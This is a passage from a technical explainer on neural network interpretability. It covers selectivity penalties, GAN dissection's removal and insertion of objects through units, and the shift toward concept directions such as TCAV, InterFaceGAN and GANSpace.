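Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise a different objection to ablation in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Removing a unit tests a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". The network may fail without the unit because its other weights were adjusted to work with it. If the unit had never become selective, training might have found an equally good solution. Ablation therefore can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

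They tested this by changing what training rewards:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, whose units must be selective because each represents a class. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
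|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | down about 1 point |

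Rewarding selectivity hurt the performance of all three networks. Even the smallest reward lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and that networks may learn so much of it that they perform worse.

A network could avoid the penalty and stay selective by rotating its selective directions away from individual units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks hadn't moved all their selectivity into other directions. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the maximum was much the same at every strength of penalty. Those layers may well have kept their class information in directions that mix several units.

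The case against selectivity is also weaker for late layers. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet-18's accuracy rose by less than half a point at best and ResNet-20's fell. Applying it only to the first three layers improved ResNet-18 and hardly changed ResNet-20. Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer.

A penalty on class selectivity also doesn't necessarily remove concept detectors, because a unit that detects something common to many classes, like the sky, already has a fairly low class-selectivity score. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing units tuned to edges at a particular angle did more harm than removing less tuned ones, so selectivity for simple features may matter even where class selectivity doesn't.

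In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn class-selective units if they can do without them. They tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

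A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers made the network clearly less accurate when applied from the start of training, but did little harm if it began after the first pass through the training data or later. So these networks apparently need selective units only briefly, and Ranadive and colleagues describe the ones that remain as vestiges. They suspect that the units offer a crude shortcut while the network is still close to computing plain weighted sums, but they haven't established how this helps later training.

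They also ran ablations on the finished network. Removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. This pattern fits both the negative correlation in the early layers of Morcos and colleagues' networks and the importance of the snow and mountain units near the output of VGG-16.

### Matching the experiment to the claim

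Penalising selectivity during training is the better test of general claims about what networks need, while removing units is more relevant to how a particular trained network reaches its answers. A network that learned a snow detector may still rely on it to recognise ski resorts, even if another network can learn to recognise them without selective units. When units are removed, the effect should be measured separately for each class, and a lack of damage shouldn't be taken as proof that a unit is unused. Keeping only a few units adds evidence that they are enough for the task.

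In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that much of the confusion comes from vague claims. For example, no experiment could refute the statement that feature-selective units are "the foundation" of how networks function. The prediction that such units exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without doing anything. A better prediction is that removing them lowers accuracy.

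The strongest version of Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis predicts which objects a network will recognize less accurately after part of it is removed, and how large the drop will be. If the network relies on single units for curves, removing a curve unit should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for units that are more selective for curves. If the network relies more on a combination of units, removing the direction for curves should do more damage than removing any one unit. Zhou and colleagues had tested something close to the first prediction, but they compared units only with random directions, not with the best direction for a concept. Leavitt and Morcos proposed the second comparison but didn't run it. They cite GAN dissection as a good example of a causal test, because researchers change chosen units in an image generator and check whether particular objects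 appear or disappear.

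## How does GAN dissection remove and insert objects?

When researchers remove a unit from an image generator, they can see the effect in the picture, whereas with a classifier they have to infer the unit's role from a change in accuracy. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this to test whether a generator has units for objects such as trees and doors, and whether those units cause the objects to appear.

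### How a generator makes an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train together. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, the *latent vector*, into an image. The *discriminator* receives real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, which makes its images look increasingly like photographs. The photographs have no labels, so the generator never receives the word "tree" or the outline of one.

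Most of the experiments used Progressive GAN, a design from 2018. It passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers and outputs an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Early layers work on a coarse grid, which later layers refine. Bau and colleagues worked mainly on layer 4, which has 512 units. Each unit has a map of 8 by 8 positions, so one position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished image. They studied separate generators for churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes.

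Write z for the latent vector, h for the layers up to the one under study, and f for the layers after it. Then

r = h(z) and image = f(r)

where r is the full set of activations in that layer. The later layers receive nothing except r, so r must contain everything that the image shows. Finding that a probe can read trees from r would therefore be no surprise. Bau and colleagues asked a narrower question, which is whether a small set of units determines whether a tree appears at a given place, while the other units hardly matter.

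A classifier's tree unit fires because there is a tree in the photograph, whereas a generator's tree unit fires before there is any picture. If the unit's activations match the trees in the finished picture, it may help produce them, but the match could also be a coincidence of how the layer is organised.

### Matching units to the generated image

The first phase, *dissection*, adapts the IoU score from the 2017 work on classifiers. Generated images come without labels, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network trained on labelled photographs to assign each pixel to a class. It recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves to find units that specialise in one part.

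They changed how to set the threshold on a unit's activations, too. The 2017 method kept the top 0.5% for every unit. The new method chooses a threshold for each pair of unit and concept by maximising

mutual information ÷ joint entropy

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in the unit's mask reduces uncertainty about whether it belongs to the concept. Joint entropy is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio of mutual information to joint entropy is 0 if mask membership and concept membership are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. The threshold is chosen using different images from those used for the score.

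This fixes a problem with large objects. Under the old rule, a flawless detector of something that covers an eighth of all pixels scored an IoU of only 0.04, because its mask could never be big enough. For that small mask the information ratio is about 0.03, while for a mask that covers the whole object it is 1. The new rule therefore picks the larger mask, and the IoU rises to 1. (In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues went back to a fixed threshold, this time the top 1%.)

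One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not specific to one pattern of pixels. Often, many units matched the same concept. For example, 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator matched sofas.

The generator's first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards most matches were for materials, edges and colours. In the classifiers, object units were most common near the output. The difference makes sense because a classifier goes from pixels to objects, while a generator goes from random numbers to objects and then to pixels.

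As a check, Bau and colleagues asked paid workers to describe the 512 units of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The other 311, about 60% of the layer, had no such word. Dissection labeled 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. The five rejected labels may not be wrong, because the workers had seen only the 20 images that activated each unit most. One unit's top 20 images mostly showed sofas, but across 1,000 images the unit mostly matched ceilings. Of the 47 units that dissection did not label, one drew white bars across the top and bottom of the image, and the segmentation model has no class for these.

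### Forcing units off and on

The second phase is *intervention*. To ablate a set of units, Bau and colleagues set their activations to zero at chosen positions and run the later layers to produce the image. To insert an object, they set the units to constant values k. Each class of object has its own k, which contains every unit's average activation at positions where the generator draws that class. The average gives more weight to positions that the object covers more fully.

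The segmentation model then measures how much of the object is present after each intervention. The *average causal effect* of a set of units on a class is

average amount after insertion − average amount after ablation

taken over many images and positions. To compare rare classes with common ones, they divide by the amount normally present. Suppose doors usually cover 2% of the pixels, and that they cover 5% after insertion and 1% after ablation. The difference is 4 percentage points, and dividing by 2% gives an effect of 2. A set of units can get a high score just by being good at adding the object, so it helps to look at removal separately as well.

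Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the next problem was to find the right set. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention affects it:

activation after ablation = (1 − α) × r

activation after insertion = α × k + (1 − α) × r

With a weight of 1, the unit goes all the way to zero or to k. With a weight of 0, it keeps its current activation. Here is the calculation for a layer with three units at one position:

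| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight α | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant k | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Current activation r | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After insertion | 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| After ablation | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Insertion gives (4, 1, 1). Ablation gives (0, 0, 1), the layer's original values, because the two units with non-zero weights were already at zero. A position like this can therefore provide information about insertion but not removal. For this reason, half the positions used in the search already contained the object. The other half did not, but would have contained it if all the units had been set to k.

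The search starts with weights proportional to each unit's IoU for the class, then adjusts them step by step to minimise

−(average causal effect) + λ × (length of the list of weights)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the search should prefer small weights. Unlike the L1 penalty that picked out the sentiment neuron, this penalty shrinks weights without pushing many of them to exactly zero. So the search produces a ranking and not a natural set of door units. Bau and colleagues kept the 20 largest weights and set the other 492 to zero, using the same number for every class and every generator to make the comparisons fair.

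The 2020 paper dropped the search and simply took the 20 units with the highest IoU.

### Removing trees, windows and chairs

Bau and colleagues ranked the units of a church generator by how well they matched trees. Ablating the top 20 units throughout the image reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The images had fewer and smaller trees, but the buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before.

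The altered image showed walls and windows where a tree had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the generator models more of the scene than it displays, including the parts of a building behind a tree. They may be right, but zeroing the tree units also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may just fill the gap with whatever wall suits the surroundings. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the activations for details of the hidden wall before the units were zeroed.

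In conference rooms, ablating 20 units per class erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as tables and chairs were to remove from conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took the window's place.

Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always includes it. Conference rooms need chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. But the fixed limit of 20 units could also explain the difficulty. If a generator has as many chair units as the living-room generator has sofa units, removing 20 would leave more than 40 still working. The two explanations may be connected, since a generator might devote more units to an object that belongs in every image. Ablating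 larger sets of chair units would show how much of the difficulty comes from the limit.

### Where a door will go

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to their door values at a single position of the 8 by 8 grid. If that position was on a building, a door usually appeared. Its size, angle, material and style matched the building, although the 20 activations were the same every time. If there was already a door there, it got bigger. So these units seem to make a door appear, while the rest of the layer and the later layers determine what it looks like.

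In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues tried adding a door at every position in 10,000 images by raising each door unit to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but nearly impossible to add to a tree or the sky.

To find out what happens to inserted doors that don't appear, the 2018 study measured how much the same insertion changed each later layer, relative to each unit's usual activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger for insertions on a building than for those among trees or in the sky. The door signal therefore enters the network in every case, but later layers suppress it when the surroundings don't fit.

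Bau and colleagues list how this happens as an open question. Part of the answer may be that the insertion is incomplete. At a position in the sky, the other 492 units keep their sky values, and so do the units at neighbouring positions. The later layers compute weighted sums over all of these, and 20 door values may not be enough to outweigh them, in which case the network needs no special mechanism for rejecting doors.

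### Units that draw mistakes

Some units were most active in images with obvious defects, such as smears and distorted patches, which researchers call *artifacts*. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts. They then ablated these units.

They measured the improvement with the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of those numbers in the two collections. If there were only one number per image, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula would be

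FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The full version also accounts for correlations between the numbers. A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

Ablating the 20 artifact units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People who compared the original and altered images preferred the altered version 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random units. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short record of a talk about the same work, reports a drop in FID from 52.87 to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%. It doesn't explain why its figures differ, but the relative improvement in FID is about the same.

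Random removal is a good control because it shows that the gain does not come from removing just any units. However, the 10,000 generated images were ones in which the artifact units were highly active, so the FID figures measure the size of the gain on the generator's bad images, not on its usual output.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed their FID. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the hand-picked list.

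Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this automatic method on 1,000 defective images from each of three generators. They compared it with two methods of their own. In the first, they trained a classifier to recognise defective images, used it to locate the defects, and removed the units that overlapped most with those defects. In the second, they turned these units down in several layers instead of setting them to zero in one layer.

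| FID of the images (lower is better) | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unaltered | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units that overlap with defects removed | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Such units turned down in several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Images without defects, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

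The automatic method from 2018 improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, partly because a high FID doesn't always mean a defect. In one layer of the church generator, the unit with the fifth-highest FID was most active in images that looked natural. An unusual subject can presumably also raise FID.

Tousi and colleagues also found that each type of artifact involved several units. To repair one kind of texture error, they had to pick 15 units by hand, because the automatic top 20 missed some of them. Removing more units shrank a stain in one image but also spoiled the trees and the church. People judged only about half of the images repaired with the team's best method to be free of defects.

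In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021), Jeong, Han and Choi looked for artifact units without labels. They had noticed that the units that caused defects were often active only for a small range of latent vectors, and they used this to choose which units to suppress. Suppressing these units raised a measure of realism for single images in five of seven generators, but lowered it in the church and bedroom versions of Progressive GAN, where the defects were severe.

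### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues turned the method into a painting program called GANPaint. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", stands for a set of 20 units (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019, *GAN Dissection* project page). The user picks a concept and brushes over part of a generated image. The program then raises those units' activations at the brushed positions, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing, and the later layers redraw the picture. In one example, a user paints a dome over a steeple and the generator blends it into the roof. Painting an object in an unsuitable place, such as a door in the sky, typically does nothing.

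The first version could edit only images that the generator had made. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) extended it to real photographs. The program first searches for activations that roughly reproduce the photograph. This loses detail, and a church generator tends to leave out people and cars because it can't draw them well. After the user's edit, the program takes about 30 seconds to learn small corrections to the later layers, so that the unedited parts match the original. The early layers stay fixed, so the units keep their roles.

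The photo editor also has a strength setting, s, which multiplies the object's average activations. Setting s to zero erases the object, and larger values draw it more strongly. But when a user tried to erase all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces that looked like chair legs stayed behind.

### How much the experiments establish

All the measurements of objects depend on the segmentation model, which is far from perfect. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages cover hundreds of classes, and the model is probably better at common things like trees. It also learned from real photographs, so distorted images can confuse it. In an older bedroom generator, dissection found units for "sky", "ground" and "building", but these labels disappeared when the researchers left out units associated with unrealistic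 images.

The search for weights adds a further risk. It selects changes by how much they raise or lower the segmentation model's output, so in principle it could find ones that make the model mislabel pixels without changing the object much. This can't be the main effect, because the published images show trees and people disappearing. But the accuracy of a figure like 53.3% still depends on how accurately the model labels pixels.

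The evidence for causation is strong, but it applies to sets of units, and it is hard to argue that any one unit is necessary for its object. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues predicted whether an image would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy by applying a simple threshold to unit 314, which matches windows. Yet the generator often drew large windows without activating this unit, so other units must be able to draw them. Similarly, in the tree experiment, nearly half the tree pixels remained after the 20 best-matching units were removed.

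A later generator came closer to having one unit per concept. In StyleGAN2, each unit has a number, called a style channel, that scales its whole map. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that 1,871 of the 6,048 style channels in a face generator consistently affected one region of the image, such as the hair or the mouth. Different channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. On a scale where 1 means a single number controls each attribute, the style channels scored 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the shared vector from which StyleGAN2 computes them.

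Wu and colleagues still found that an attribute was typically controlled by a few channels rather than one. Their attributes are also finer than "tree" or "door", and they changed a channel over the whole image, whereas GAN dissection can change units at a single position. But their results are some of the better evidence that single units can be useful controls, and they suggest that the number of units required to control a concept depends partly on the network's design.

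### From a set of units to a direction

The formula for insertion is already close to adding a direction. Subtracting the current activations from the result gives the change that an insertion makes:

change = α × (k − r) = α × k − α × r

The first term, α × k, is the same at every position and in every image. It is a direction with non-zero weights only on the 20 chosen units. The second term depends on what the units are already doing. In the example with three units, α × k is (4, 1, 0), and the two ways of editing compare as follows:

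| Current activations | After insertion | Change made by insertion | After adding (4, 1, 0) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1) |
| (2, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (6, 3, 1) |
| (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (8, 3, 1) |

Where the chosen units are inactive, insertion gives the same result as adding a fixed direction. Where they are already partly active, insertion raises them only by the amount needed to reach the target value k, while adding the direction raises them by the same amount regardless of their activation. Insertion therefore behaves like adding a direction mainly at positions where the object is absent, which is where people want to insert it.

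Ablation is less like moving along a direction, because its change, −α × r, has no fixed part and can only scale each unit down separately. If trees and doors share units, ablating those units weakens both, whereas subtracting along a direction can remove one alone, as in the rotated layer described at the start.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, compared the two approaches on a StyleGAN2 church generator that sometimes drew watermarks, presumably copied from stock photographs in its training data. They marked the text in ten images and found the 60 units that correlated with it best. Their alternative was a *rank-one* change to the weights of one layer. If q is the layer's input at some position, this adds

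Λ × (d · q)

to the weighted sums that the layer computes. Here d is a fixed direction in the input, d · q measures how far the input points along it, and Λ is a fixed list of numbers that sets what to add in response. The edit thus responds to a combination of many units at once.

| Visible watermarks in 1,000 images | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
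| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units left some text in place and began to distort the rest of the image, while the rank-one change removed all the text and altered little else. This is a single comparison on one kind of object, and the rank-one change relied partly on the unit method, because its target was an image from which Bau and colleagues had already removed the watermark by zeroing 30 units.

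Recent image editing keeps the idea of intervening at chosen positions but replaces the 20 units with a learned direction. The directions come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes adding or subtracting such directions at selected places while a text-to-image model draws. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the edit multiplies the strength of one learned feature by a factor γ. If a patch of the image has activations r and contains the feature's direction w with strength a, its new activations are

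r + (γ − 1) × a × w

A γ of 0 removes the feature and a γ of 2 doubles it. As with insertion in GAN dissection, the size of the change depends on the current activations, but here its direction is always w. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is strongest.

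## Why did vision researchers turn from units to directions?

The simple version of this history is that researchers studied single units first and turned to directions when units disappointed them. The dates don't support it. Four years before network dissection, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relation between words has its own characteristic difference between word vectors. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". The same sum can be written as

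king + (woman − man)

and the part in brackets is a direction that leads from male words to female ones. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives another example, in which Madrid − Spain + France lands closer to Paris than to any other word.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried this arithmetic on the latent vectors of DCGAN, an early image generator, instead of on word vectors. (Radford later led the work on the sentiment neuron.) In their best-known example, described in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a man with glasses, minus a man without glasses, plus a woman without glasses, gives a woman with glasses. Single examples gave unstable results, so the team averaged three latent vectors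 for each kind of face. They also made a "turn" vector from faces looking left and right, and adding part of it to other latent vectors turned the head.

The same paper also includes an experiment on units. The team marked 52 windows by hand in generated bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to tell, from one layer's activations, whether a position was on a window. They then removed every unit with a positive weight, 200 in all. Most windows disappeared, some turned into doors or mirrors, and the images got somewhat worse. So one team was already working with both units and directions in 2015, and used a direction, the classifier's weights, to choose which units to remove.

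A year later, *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) described a "smiling" vector for a different kind of image generator. Adding more of the vector made a face smile more, and subtracting it removed the smile.

Researchers came to rely more on directions after 2017. Combinations of units matched labelled concepts better than the best single unit did, and no single unit seemed to control some attributes of a face, such as looking young. Directions were also more practical. Finding one requires only example pictures, without outlines around objects, and a direction can represent things that have no outline, like age.

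### How much does the best single unit miss?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that some concepts must share units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in the scenes a network has to interpret. To measure how much sharing occurs, they changed network dissection so that it could score combinations of units.

They kept the rule that a unit is "on" at a position if its activation there is in its top 0.5%. This gives a number m for each unit and position, 1 for on and 0 for off. For each concept they learned one weight per unit and computed

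w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

A position counts as part of the concept if the weighted sum is above zero. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur unit, 1 for a muzzle unit and −3 for a unit that responds to cats' faces. If the fur and muzzle units are on at a position, the sum is 3 and the position counts as dog. If the fur and cat-face units are on, the sum is −1 and the position doesn't count, although the fur unit alone would have marked both positions as dog.

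Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single unit on one set of images, then scored both on another. They tested two tasks on AlexNet, outlining a concept in an image (682 concepts) and detecting whether it appears anywhere in the image (1,189 concepts).

| Concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
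|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Saying whether it appears | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less informative than they look, because a single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight, so a perfectly trained combination would never do worse than a single unit on its training images. When combinations did worse on new images, the cause was usually too little data or very small objects. Of 133 failures in the fifth layer on the second task, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 training examples.

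The size of the gain is better evidence. In networks trained with labels, combinations of units scored two to four times as high as the best single unit, and in self-supervised networks they scored five to six times as high. Network dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, but some of the missing concepts were apparently present, spread over several units.

The number of units a concept needs depends on the task and the kind of concept. For outlining a concept in an image, scores peaked at 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detecting whether a concept appears, scores in most categories levelled off by about 50 units, and scenes needed only about 15. A distributed concept therefore needn't involve every unit. The peak for outlining objects, 16 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, is close to the sets of 20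 that Bau and colleagues used in generators.

Single units also served several concepts. About 15% of the units in the first layer were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, while many units in other layers were the best match for none. Some sharing was unavoidable, since there were about 11 concepts for every unit in the first layer. A shared unit also doesn't necessarily mix unrelated things. One unit in the fifth layer helped to identify sheep, horses and cows, and it seems to respond to the torsos of grazing animals, a sensible concept that Broden doesn't list.

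Single units did worst on ordinary images. On many pictures of dogs, the best dog unit had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Network dissection hides these misses because it pools the pixels of all images before computing the score. The combination of units still gave recognisable outlines of dogs and airplanes on images where it did relatively badly.

Still, the units that network dissection found were often real parts of these combinations. In the fifth layer, for 82% of concepts, the units that matched the concept well on their own also tended to get large positive weights in the combination. In the first layer, this held for 47% of concepts.

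Strictly speaking, only the second task's weights define a direction in the layer, because they apply to each unit's average activation, while the outlining weights apply to ones and zeros. Both sets can still be compared like word vectors. When Fong and Vedaldi added the outlining weights for grass and blue and subtracted those for green, the nearest concept was sky. The similarity was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the result is only suggestive.

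### Directions for any concept a user can illustrate

*Net2Vec* still depended on a fixed list of labelled concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues let users define their own. To define "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear probe then separates the two sets. The *concept activation vector* is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

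The next step measures whether moving in that direction would make the network more confident in a class such as "zebra". Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the zebra score that the later layers compute from them, and v the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each unit's activation increases. In a layer with two units, suppose the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first unit and falls at a rate of 1 with the second, so ∇h is (2, −1). If v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that image. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is

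images of zebras with S(x) > 0 ÷ all images of zebras

If S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.9. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept gets a score of 1 even if S is only slightly above zero for every image.

One test used 30 search-engine pictures for each concept. In two widely used image classifiers, "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. This fits an earlier finding that an image generated to activate a dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The networks seem to have learned arms as part of what a dumbbell looks like.

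A linear classifier always returns a direction, even for two random sets of pictures, whereas a search for units can find nothing. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier about 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and kept a concept only if its average score differed reliably from 0.5. They discarded a high score for "dotted" in zebras because it failed this test.

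They also tested the method on a problem where they knew roughly the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each one. The word was wrong more often for some networks than for others. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed whether they had learned to rely on the picture or the word, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. People who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, correctly identified whether the picture or the word was more important 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

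A direction also captures whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits or ties. They present this as a way to find biases in the examples, but it also means a high "CEO" score could reflect clothing.

The method can still be useful in practice. According to TCAV scores, a network that graded eye damage from diabetes put too much weight on a type of aneurysm when it assigned the mildest grade. Doctors associate those aneurysms with the next grade up, and the network did often assign that grade to the mildest cases.

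### Age and pose in generators

GAN dissection matched units to objects by comparing each unit's activation map with outlines of the objects in the picture. This works for a door, but no region of a picture is labelled "old", and turning a head changes nearly every pixel. So the method couldn't find units that control age or pose, even if they existed.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found directions for such attributes. The method first appeared in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019). Bolei Zhou, one of the team, had also worked on network dissection and GAN dissection.

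They generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for age, gender, smile, glasses and pose. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier to separate most of them by their latent vectors. If n is the normal to the boundary, scaled to length 1, the edit is

z′ = z + αn

where z is the original latent vector and α sets how far to move. A positive α for age makes the person older and a negative one makes them younger. In the Progressive GAN face generator, each boundary put over 95% of held-out extreme faces on the correct side, and over 75% of all the faces that weren't extreme. Some of that drop probably comes from faces that are hard to label, such as those of middle-aged people.

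Moving too far produced a different person. Some edits also changed attributes they weren't supposed to. Making someone older tended to make them look male, because in the training photographs age, gender and glasses are correlated, and the generator had learned the correlations. Shen and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting one direction from another:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

If the age direction n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and the gender direction n₂ is (0, 1), then n₁ · n₂ is 0.6, and the new age direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). Moving along it doesn't change the gender coordinate. A single unit that mixes age with gender can't be corrected this way, because a unit can only be raised or lowered. The correction also has limits. In one of the latent spaces of StyleGAN, a later generator, the directions were already almost perpendicular, and age edits still affected glasses.

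The method needs a classifier for every attribute. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found directions without one, by using *principal component analysis*. This finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. They applied it to many samples of w, the vector of 512 numbers that StyleGAN computes from z and then feeds to all its layers. An edit adds chosen amounts x of the components v:

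w′ = w + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

Only the first 20 or so components changed pose and layout. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight components of a cat generator and randomised the other 504, the cats' appearance changed but their pose stayed roughly the same. When they randomised only the first eight, the pose changed and the appearance stayed much the same. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

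The search uses no labels, but a person still has to look at what each component does and name it. Some components change several things at once. In a face generator, the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes. Other side effects reflect the training photographs. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road. Some edits had no effect on faces they didn't suit, such as adding wrinkles to a child's face, much as GAN dissection couldn't put a door in the sky.

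Härkönen and colleagues note that the axes of a GAN's input, z, are no better than random directions, because z varies equally in every direction. Anyone who edits z therefore has to look for directions. This reasoning doesn't apply to units in later layers, where the activation function can make the axes special.

Researchers who edit the latent vector also lose control over location. GAN dissection can increase the activations of door units at one position on a wall. A latent vector has no positions, so an edit applies to the whole picture. This works well for changing age or pose but poorly for adding one window.

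### Single channels that beat directions

The best evidence against a general move to directions comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared directions with style channels, each of which scales one unit's map. The style channels gave cleaner edits.

To find a channel for grey hair, they took pictures of people with grey hair and worked out how far each channel was from its usual value, measured in standard deviations. They ranked channels by
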